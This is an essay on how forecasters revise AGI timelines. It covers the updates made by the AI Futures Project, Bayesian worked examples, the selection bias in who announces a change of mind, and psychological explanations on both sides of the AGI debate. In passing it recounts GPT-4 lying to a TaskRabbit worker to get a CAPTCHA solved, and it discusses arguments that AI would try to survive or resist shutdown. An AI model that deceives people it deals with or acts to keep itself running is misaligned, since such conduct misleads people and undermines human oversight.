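When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, many readers accused him of believing company hype. He correctly predicted that four sources of progress would keep working: training on more text, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and software that lets them act as agents. But by October 2026 he had decided he had been too cautious. This change was relatively easy because he only had to expect more of what he already believed.

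Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for AGI later after publishing *AI 2027*, but in November 2026 the project's whole team brought its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They had last published forecasts less than three months earlier, and even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. They then used several methods to re-estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

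| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

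The estimates are close together, but several rely on recent data about the same company, so they are not independent. The February date moved later when the team also required the model to match a smaller speed-up in May. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and asked readers to point out mistakes.

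The team wants companies to pause or slow AI development, so it has a motive to make AGI seem close. But Kokotajlo still moved his date later, which made the case for a pause less urgent.

### Were these changes the right size?

In laboratory experiments, people often change their minds too little in response to new evidence. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards described two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and the other with 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random, draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red bag at 70–80%, but the correct answer is 97%. With AI, nobody knows the equivalent of the bags' contents, so people can agree about a result and still disagree about how much more likely it would be if AGI were near.

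The AI Futures Project's change depends on how much one trusts METR. Suppose a forecaster accepts the model's figure and gives a 4% chance that AI has sped up progress so much. Suppose also that METR would report such a speed-up 50% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The probability of a correct report is then 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, and the probability of a mistaken one is 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096. After reading the report, the forecaster should put the chance that the speed-up is real at only 17% (0.02 out of 0.116) and consider a mistake by METR more likely.

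If METR would make this mistake only one time in a hundred, the answer rises to 68%. Lifland and colleagues must therefore have trusted METR a great deal, or trusted their own model less than its figures implied. Either could be reasonable, especially since they had other evidence. But METR's estimate was uncertain and much of its evidence is secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the change was too large.

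A series of revisions is easier to judge than a single revision. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should make it now. Someone whose dates keep moving earlier has probably been changing them too little each time. Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier, so they do not show this fault.

Forecasters can also change their minds too much. If someone starts with a probability *p*, the squares of all their later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*). For a forecast that starts at 50%, this is 0.25. Going from 50% to 30% and then to 70% already adds up to 0.20 (0.2² + 0.4²), before anyone knows the answer. A good forecaster could do this once, but someone who does it on question after question is overreacting.

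The LEAP survey in spring 2026 could show how quickly forecasters respond to a new result. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. Comparing answers from before and after that date would show how much the result changed forecasts, though late respondents might differ in other ways.

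### Sceptics who held their position

Some prominent sceptics saw the same results and kept their main view. Whether that was reasonable depends on what their view had led them to expect. A famous proof is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that society adopts technology slowly. It would be strong evidence against it if hospitals and courts reorganised around AI within two years. Gary Marcus has less excuse on mathematics, where he dismissed a forecast that came true. He can still reasonably doubt that AI will manage open-ended work, but he should be less confident in his judgement of what AI cannot do.

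Williams is sceptical mainly about the speed and scale of change, but thinks it would be wrong to dismiss believers in imminent superintelligence as charlatans, partly because they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records. A sceptic can therefore concede a good deal to them without predicting an earlier date for AGI.

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that people who expect transformative AI to take a very long time now have the burden of proof, because AI companies' revenue growth would have to slow dramatically for them to be right. Growth could slow for many reasons, but sceptics who expect a slowdown should say when. The essay also describes a survey that asked economists to assume that by 2030 AI would outperform top humans in research, coding and leadership, and do nearly all physical tasks. They still projected economic growth of only 3.5% a year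 by 2050, so even the arrival of AGI would not settle for them how much it would change the economy.

### Who announces a change of mind?

People who announce that they were wrong about AGI timelines are not a representative sample. Suppose that among 1,000 researchers, 100 move their forecasts earlier, 60 move them later and 840 keep them. If 20% of those who moved earlier write about it, along with 5% of those who moved later and 1% of those who didn't move, readers will see 20 posts about earlier forecasts, three about later ones and about eight about no change. They could easily conclude that most researchers had changed their minds, when 84% had not.

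Journalists add to this effect because a reversal makes a better story. In November 2026, Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), but few editors would run an article about someone who had been roughly right. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does, are a better guide because they also include people with no change of mind to report.

People who expect AGI soon can revise their dates without announcing a change of mind. In January 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would most likely surpass almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. A month later, he wrote that something similar would "possibly" exist by then, and almost certainly by 2030. Forethought calls this a clarification, but it could also be a small move towards a later date. A reader who saw only the first statement would think Amodei more confident than he was.

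People also learn from each other's changes of mind. In the institute's 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their views. Learning from peers makes sense if they have separate evidence, but many forecasters read the same reports. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, then reads a report that is four times as likely to appear if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. The reader should move to 31%. If the reader then sees two colleagues change their minds because of the same report, and treats each change as new evidence of equal strength, the estimate rises to 88%.

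## When is it fair to explain a view of AGI by psychology?

People on both sides of the AGI debate often explain why their opponents hold a view before showing that it is false. Some of these explanations are probably right, but even a correct one is rarely evidence about when AGI will arrive. Motives matter much more when we have to take someone's word for a claim.

### Explanations of doubt

Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists, proposed conceptual, emotional and practical reasons why so many people disagree. As Johnson reports, the conceptual reason is that people confuse AGI with superintelligence or expect it to be perfect. The emotional reason is that they fear social upheaval and the loss of humans' special standing. The practical reason is that industry leaders often judge AI by profitability and so demand perfect reliability or instant learning, which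 nobody demands of an individual person.

The conceptual part is the easiest to check, because anyone can ask a critic what they mean by AGI. The practical part describes a real difference in standards, but a hospital is not wrong to insist on reliability. The emotional part has the least support, since people who feel threatened by AI tend to rate it as slightly *more* capable.

Chen and colleagues also accuse some critics of a bias in favour of humans. In the Daily Nous discussion, Tim Maudlin replied that these critics are using all the evidence. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but would look harder after learning that many people had spent years making convincing fakes. In the same way, Maudlin thinks good answers are better evidence of intelligence when they come from a person than from a machine that engineers built to produce them. He may be wrong, but calling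 his view bias does not answer his argument. Another reader, Will Conner, pointed out that many people willingly call some molluscs intelligent, so the view that intelligence needs a body is hardly a prejudice in favour of humans.

Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety, has described five psychological reasons why people dismiss the danger from AGI. These reasons concern the risk from AGI more than when it will arrive, and Ivanov accepts that there are also rational arguments for dismissing the danger.

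The first is self-interest. Ivanov imagines a manager who expects AI to pay for a house and a daughter's education, and who therefore avoids thinking about catastrophe and says nothing about it in public. Many people in the industry have such motives. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement about extinction, so self-interest does not always keep people quiet. Self-interest also gives the manager a reason to hope that AGI is close.

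The second is denial, in which people cope with anxiety by persuading themselves that its cause does not exist. Ivanov and Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, give examples in a published conversation. Ivanov's mother said she wanted to believe the danger was not real, and Meindertsma often hears people say they would rather not look into the subject because it sounds so bad. But someone who avoids a subject may still believe the bad news, and surveys have not found the pattern that denial would produce.

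Ivanov's third reason is social pressure. For example, a young researcher hears two confident senior speakers and then skips her own slides about extinction. The smoke-filled room experiment is some evidence that this happens, though its subjects were not AI researchers.

The fourth reason, that people have no picture of an AI catastrophe, has better experimental support. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a fictitious disease. Those who read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than those who read about headaches and muscle aches. Ivanov lived in Russia before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and recalls that most friends dismissed the signs of war because they could not imagine it. However, Ivanov is very worried about an AI catastrophe despite having no clear picture of one.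 Asking for a concrete scenario is also a reasonable way to test a vague claim.

The last reason is that alarmed people put others off. Ivanov's example is a software developer who reads an overwrought thread about AI, is reminded of environmental activists and stops listening. Nadia Bashir and colleagues (2013) found that people were less willing to adopt environmentally friendly habits when a stereotypical activist recommended them. The study measured willingness to act, so it does not show that an irritating campaigner makes people think a disaster is less likely.

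### Explanations of belief

People have offered as many psychological explanations for belief in near-term AGI as for scepticism about it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell blames overconfident predictions on four fallacies.

One mistake is to treat any success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison works well against chess programs, which could only play chess, but less well against a model that can write software, draft a contract and design a website.

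Another mistake is to assume that what is hard for people must be hard for machines. Computers mastered chess long before robots could walk down a crowded pavement, so a machine that proves a theorem may still be unable to run a kitchen. This remains a useful warning, but Mitchell's 2021 examples of the hardest things for machines included carrying on a conversation, which language models now do well.

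Mitchell also warns about "wishful mnemonics", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for names that describe abilities a programmer has yet to prove a program has. A programmer who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it does. The names of tests can mislead in the same way. When a program beats people on a dataset with "reading comprehension" in its name, journalists write that computers read better than humans, although the program may have learned shortcuts that work only on that dataset.

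Mitchell's remaining fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and can exist without a body. This is a disputed theory about minds, so someone who accepts it has not necessarily reasoned badly. The other three are mistakes a reader can look for in an argument without knowing anything about the person who made it, so they are more useful than a theory about what believers secretly want.

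People also see minds where there are none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of moving triangles and a circle, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people. Few people worry that a program that generates videos will try to stay switched on. Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that language models seem to have a survival instinct because they use language so well.

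The essay gives an example of how such impressions spread. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told how GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and lied that it had poor eyesight. The model did invent the lie, but the transcripts show that researchers had told it to hire someone and had given it an account, a false name and a credit card.

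But the tendency to see minds in machines does not explain every fear about them. Geoffrey Hinton gave the magazine the argument from instrumental convergence, in which even a machine without feelings would try to survive as a means to its goal. Mitchell answered with the argument that a person fetching coffee does not try to seize the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop them. This is a fair objection to the extreme version, though the person would probably still avoid danger on the way in order to get the coffee. Neither argument is about when AGI will arrive.

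Vivid stories can also persuade people too easily, which is the reverse of Ivanov's fourth reason. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* US–Soviet relations would be suspended that year. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* may therefore seem more likely than a bare forecast of AGI by the same date, even though each added detail could turn out to be wrong.

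### Prophets and conspiracy theorists

Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs, compares talk of AGI to prophecies of the end of the world, with believers uploading their minds and living forever while everyone else suffers a robot apocalypse (Lindsay, 2025, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*). *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) likewise describes tech "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

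The likeness is real, but scientists who warned of a pandemic before 2020 also predicted a disaster that would divide history into before and after. Lindsay has a separate argument that the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 is approximately zero, drawn from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks that good judgement requires commitments that machines lack. Such commitments may well matter for a general deciding whether to attack, but it is less obvious that software has to care about a set of accounts to get them right. Lindsay also defines AGI as a single system that exceeds humans in *all* areas of cognition, which is closer to superintelligence.

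*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an article for MIT Technology Review, lists what a conspiracy theory needs. It must be flexible enough to survive failed predictions, promise a better future to those who uncover hidden truths, and offer salvation from the horrors of the world. Heaven thinks AGI "just about checks all those boxes" but admits that the analogy is imperfect and that AI researchers have achieved impressive results. *Intelligence artificielle générale* (Guillaud, 2025), a French summary of the article, repeats the admission, but its headline omits it and calls AGI the tech industry's "délire complotiste", or conspiracist delusion.

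Heaven's best evidence of flexibility is that after GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, they moved their dates for AGI later instead of giving up on it. But a sensible forecaster should move a date later after a disappointing result, and forecasters moved their dates earlier again when progress sped up in 2026. Jeremy Cohen, an academic whom Heaven interviewed, once studied a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, the others concluded that each death was a kind of suicide, so no death could reduce their confidence. By contrast, a forecast of AGI by 2030 that defines AGI clearly will be plainly wrong if 2030 passes without it.

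People who believe AGI is near also use psychology to explain why others are sceptical. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Heaven that most people believe only what they see in front of them. David Krueger, who thought AGI was perhaps five years away, said the real article of faith was that it *won't* happen. Each side can accuse the other of faith, so the accusation does little to show which is right.

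### A view's origin does not make it false

Sceptics were explaining AI researchers' motives long before language models existed. The British government's research council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field, and he spent two months studying it. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which is famous for its harsh verdict, he also speculated about why men build robots. He wrote that some people attribute men's hard work in creative fields to an urge to compensate for being unable to give birth. If so, building robots might be the ideal compensation. His evidence was that robots of the time played games, did puzzles and stacked blocks, as children do.

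A simpler explanation is that computers of the time could manage little more than games and blocks. But the idea was still around more than fifty years later, when the philosopher Shannon Vallor told Heaven that it flatters people to think they are "giving birth to machine gods". Krueger said some AI researchers, usually ones without children, see their work as akin to having them.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ignored the speculation about men and childbirth when he replied to Lighthill (McCarthy, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*). He argued that Lighthill had overlooked the field's main aim, studying problem solving in its own right, whether brains or machines did it. He also conceded that AI research had been "only moderately successful" and that some researchers' forecasts had failed. McCarthy mentioned that he would lose a £250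 bet if chess programs did not improve enough by 1978. He lost the bet, and the speculation would not have helped anyone predict that.

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The astronomer Johannes Kepler was drawn to the idea that the planets go round the Sun partly because he thought the central Sun represented God the Father. This was a poor reason, but the idea was correct. The writer C. S. Lewis mocked the fallacy by inventing a man called Ezekiel Bulver, whose career began when he overheard his parents arguing. His father said that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replied that he only said so because he was a man.

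A belief's origin can still show that it is unsupported. Suppose Priya expects AGI by 2030 and realises that her only reason is that everyone at her company expects it. She should set that belief aside and adopt whatever estimate the other evidence supports, which might be a 10% or a 40% chance. Discovering her bias is not evidence that AGI is far away. Likewise, a sceptic who discovers that his doubt came from pride has not learned that AGI is near.

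### When we rely on someone's word

Motive matters when people give their opinion without evidence that others can check. Suppose you think AGI is as likely to be near as far, and then hear an expert express doubt that it is near. If the expert would express doubt either way, the odds remain even. If the expert would express doubt 80% of the time when AGI is far and 40% of the time when it is near, their doubt is twice as likely if AGI is far. The odds that it is far then rise to two to one, a probability of about 67%.

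You would learn even more if this second expert voiced no doubt. That would happen 20% of the time if AGI was far off and 60% of the time if it was near, so the odds would become three to one that it is near.

If you cannot tell which kind of expert you are listening to, and think each equally likely, you would average the two and expect to hear doubt 90% of the time if AGI is far and 70% if it is near. Hearing doubt then makes the odds nine to seven, or about a 56% chance, that AGI is far. Suspecting that someone is biased is therefore a reason to rely on them less, but not to believe the opposite of what they say.

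The same reasoning applies to the head of an AI company. A statement that goes against their interests is stronger evidence than one that serves them. Suppose they would say AGI is near 90% of the time when it is near and 60% of the time when it is far. Starting from even odds, hearing them say it is near raises the odds that it is near to only three to two. They would say AGI is far, against their interests, 40% of the time when it is far and 10% of the time when it is near, so hearing that raises the odds that it is far to four to one.

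An expert's record gives a rough estimate of these percentages. A reader could list milestones that the expert commented on in advance, then compare how often the expert doubted the ones AI reached on time with how often they doubted the ones it missed. An expert who doubted nearly all of both is a poor guide, and the reader can conclude this without guessing whether the cause is pride, caution or habit.

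Motive matters less when someone gives an argument that others can check. A computer-checked proof is just as good if the company that produced it wants to sell shares. But someone with a stake in the conclusion can still mislead by leaving things out. An estate agent may truthfully describe the garden and the new kitchen without mentioning the nearby motorway, so a buyer should check the facts and ask what is missing.

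### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers disagree about what to do when someone who is just as well informed and careful reaches a different conclusion. David Christensen's example is two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are usually equally reliable, neither has good reason to assume the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident. Thomas Kelly objects that the evidence still matters. If one friend did the sum correctly, that friend had better reasons for their answer, even though the other was equally sure.

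Kelly's objection is hard to apply to AGI, because both sides think they reasoned correctly. Christensen's view is easier to use, but the two sides should find out whether they have the same evidence before they average their estimates. Suppose Marta and Lee each began with a 50% chance of AGI by 2031, and Marta now says 10% and Lee 60%. If they studied the same evidence and judged it differently, about 35% is a reasonable compromise. But if they studied separate evidence, and both judged it well, they should combine it. Marta's evidence favours a later date by nine to one, and Lee's favours an earlier one by three to two. Together they favour a later date by six to one, which leaves a 14% chance of AGI by 2031.

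A good reason to trust someone's judgement less has to come from outside the disagreement, such as a record of poor forecasts. Deciding that someone is biased, and so not an equal, because they disagree so badly assumes the answer to the question in dispute. Anyone who suspects bias in others must also look for it in themselves, which is difficult. Emily Pronin and colleagues (2002) found that people considered themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American. Meindertsma and Ivanov admit that problems in the other camp are easier to see, and suggest that two sceptics discussing people who fear AI would find plenty to criticise.

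### Does pointing out bias help?

Accusing opponents of bias seems more likely to harden their views than to change them. The first two readers to comment on Chen and colleagues' argument at Daily Nous objected to the suggestion that critics were biased. One thought a compelling argument would not have needed it. Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin (2008) found that people who see their opponents as biased are more inclined to respond with conflict than with cooperation.

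Asking people a specific question can reduce bias more than telling them to be fair. In 1984 Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies to read, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. Participants tended to find fault with the study they disliked and became more extreme in their views. Asking them to be as objective as possible made no difference, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite reduced the bias. The experiment was not about AGI, but people can ask themselves the same question about a benchmark result without first admitting to any fear or ambition.

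### Tests for either side

A good first step is to ask Lord's question, which is whether someone would have judged the same evidence the same way if the result had gone the other way. A sceptic who dismisses GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games because games are artificial should ask whether a score of 5% would have seemed equally meaningless. A believer who is impressed that AI can now do 41% of a set of freelance projects should ask whether 10% would have made AGI seem further away.

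It also helps to remove every sentence about motives and see which arguments remain. Chen and colleagues' argument that AGI exists is unaffected. Lindsay still has Haugeland's point about caring, and Heaven still has several objections, including that nobody agrees on what AGI is and that intelligence is not a quantity engineers can simply increase. Readers can assess all of these arguments without deciding whether anyone is frightened, greedy or religious.

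A psychological explanation is also useful only if it rules something out, by predicting who will hold which view. Fear could lead one person to deny that AGI is near and another to insist that it is, so fear alone doesn't explain either view. Similarly, the wish to feel important could attract someone to building AGI, to warning about it or to exposing it as a fraud.

The prediction should then hold for people who lack the supposed motive or have the opposite one. If belief in near-term AGI comes mainly from a hope of salvation, it should be rare among people who expect AGI to be a disaster. Krueger expects superhuman AI to kill everybody and wants work on it to stop, yet thinks it could be close. If doubt comes mainly from fear for one's job, retired engineers who understand AI should expect AGI sooner than equally knowledgeable engineers who are still working. A survey could test this.
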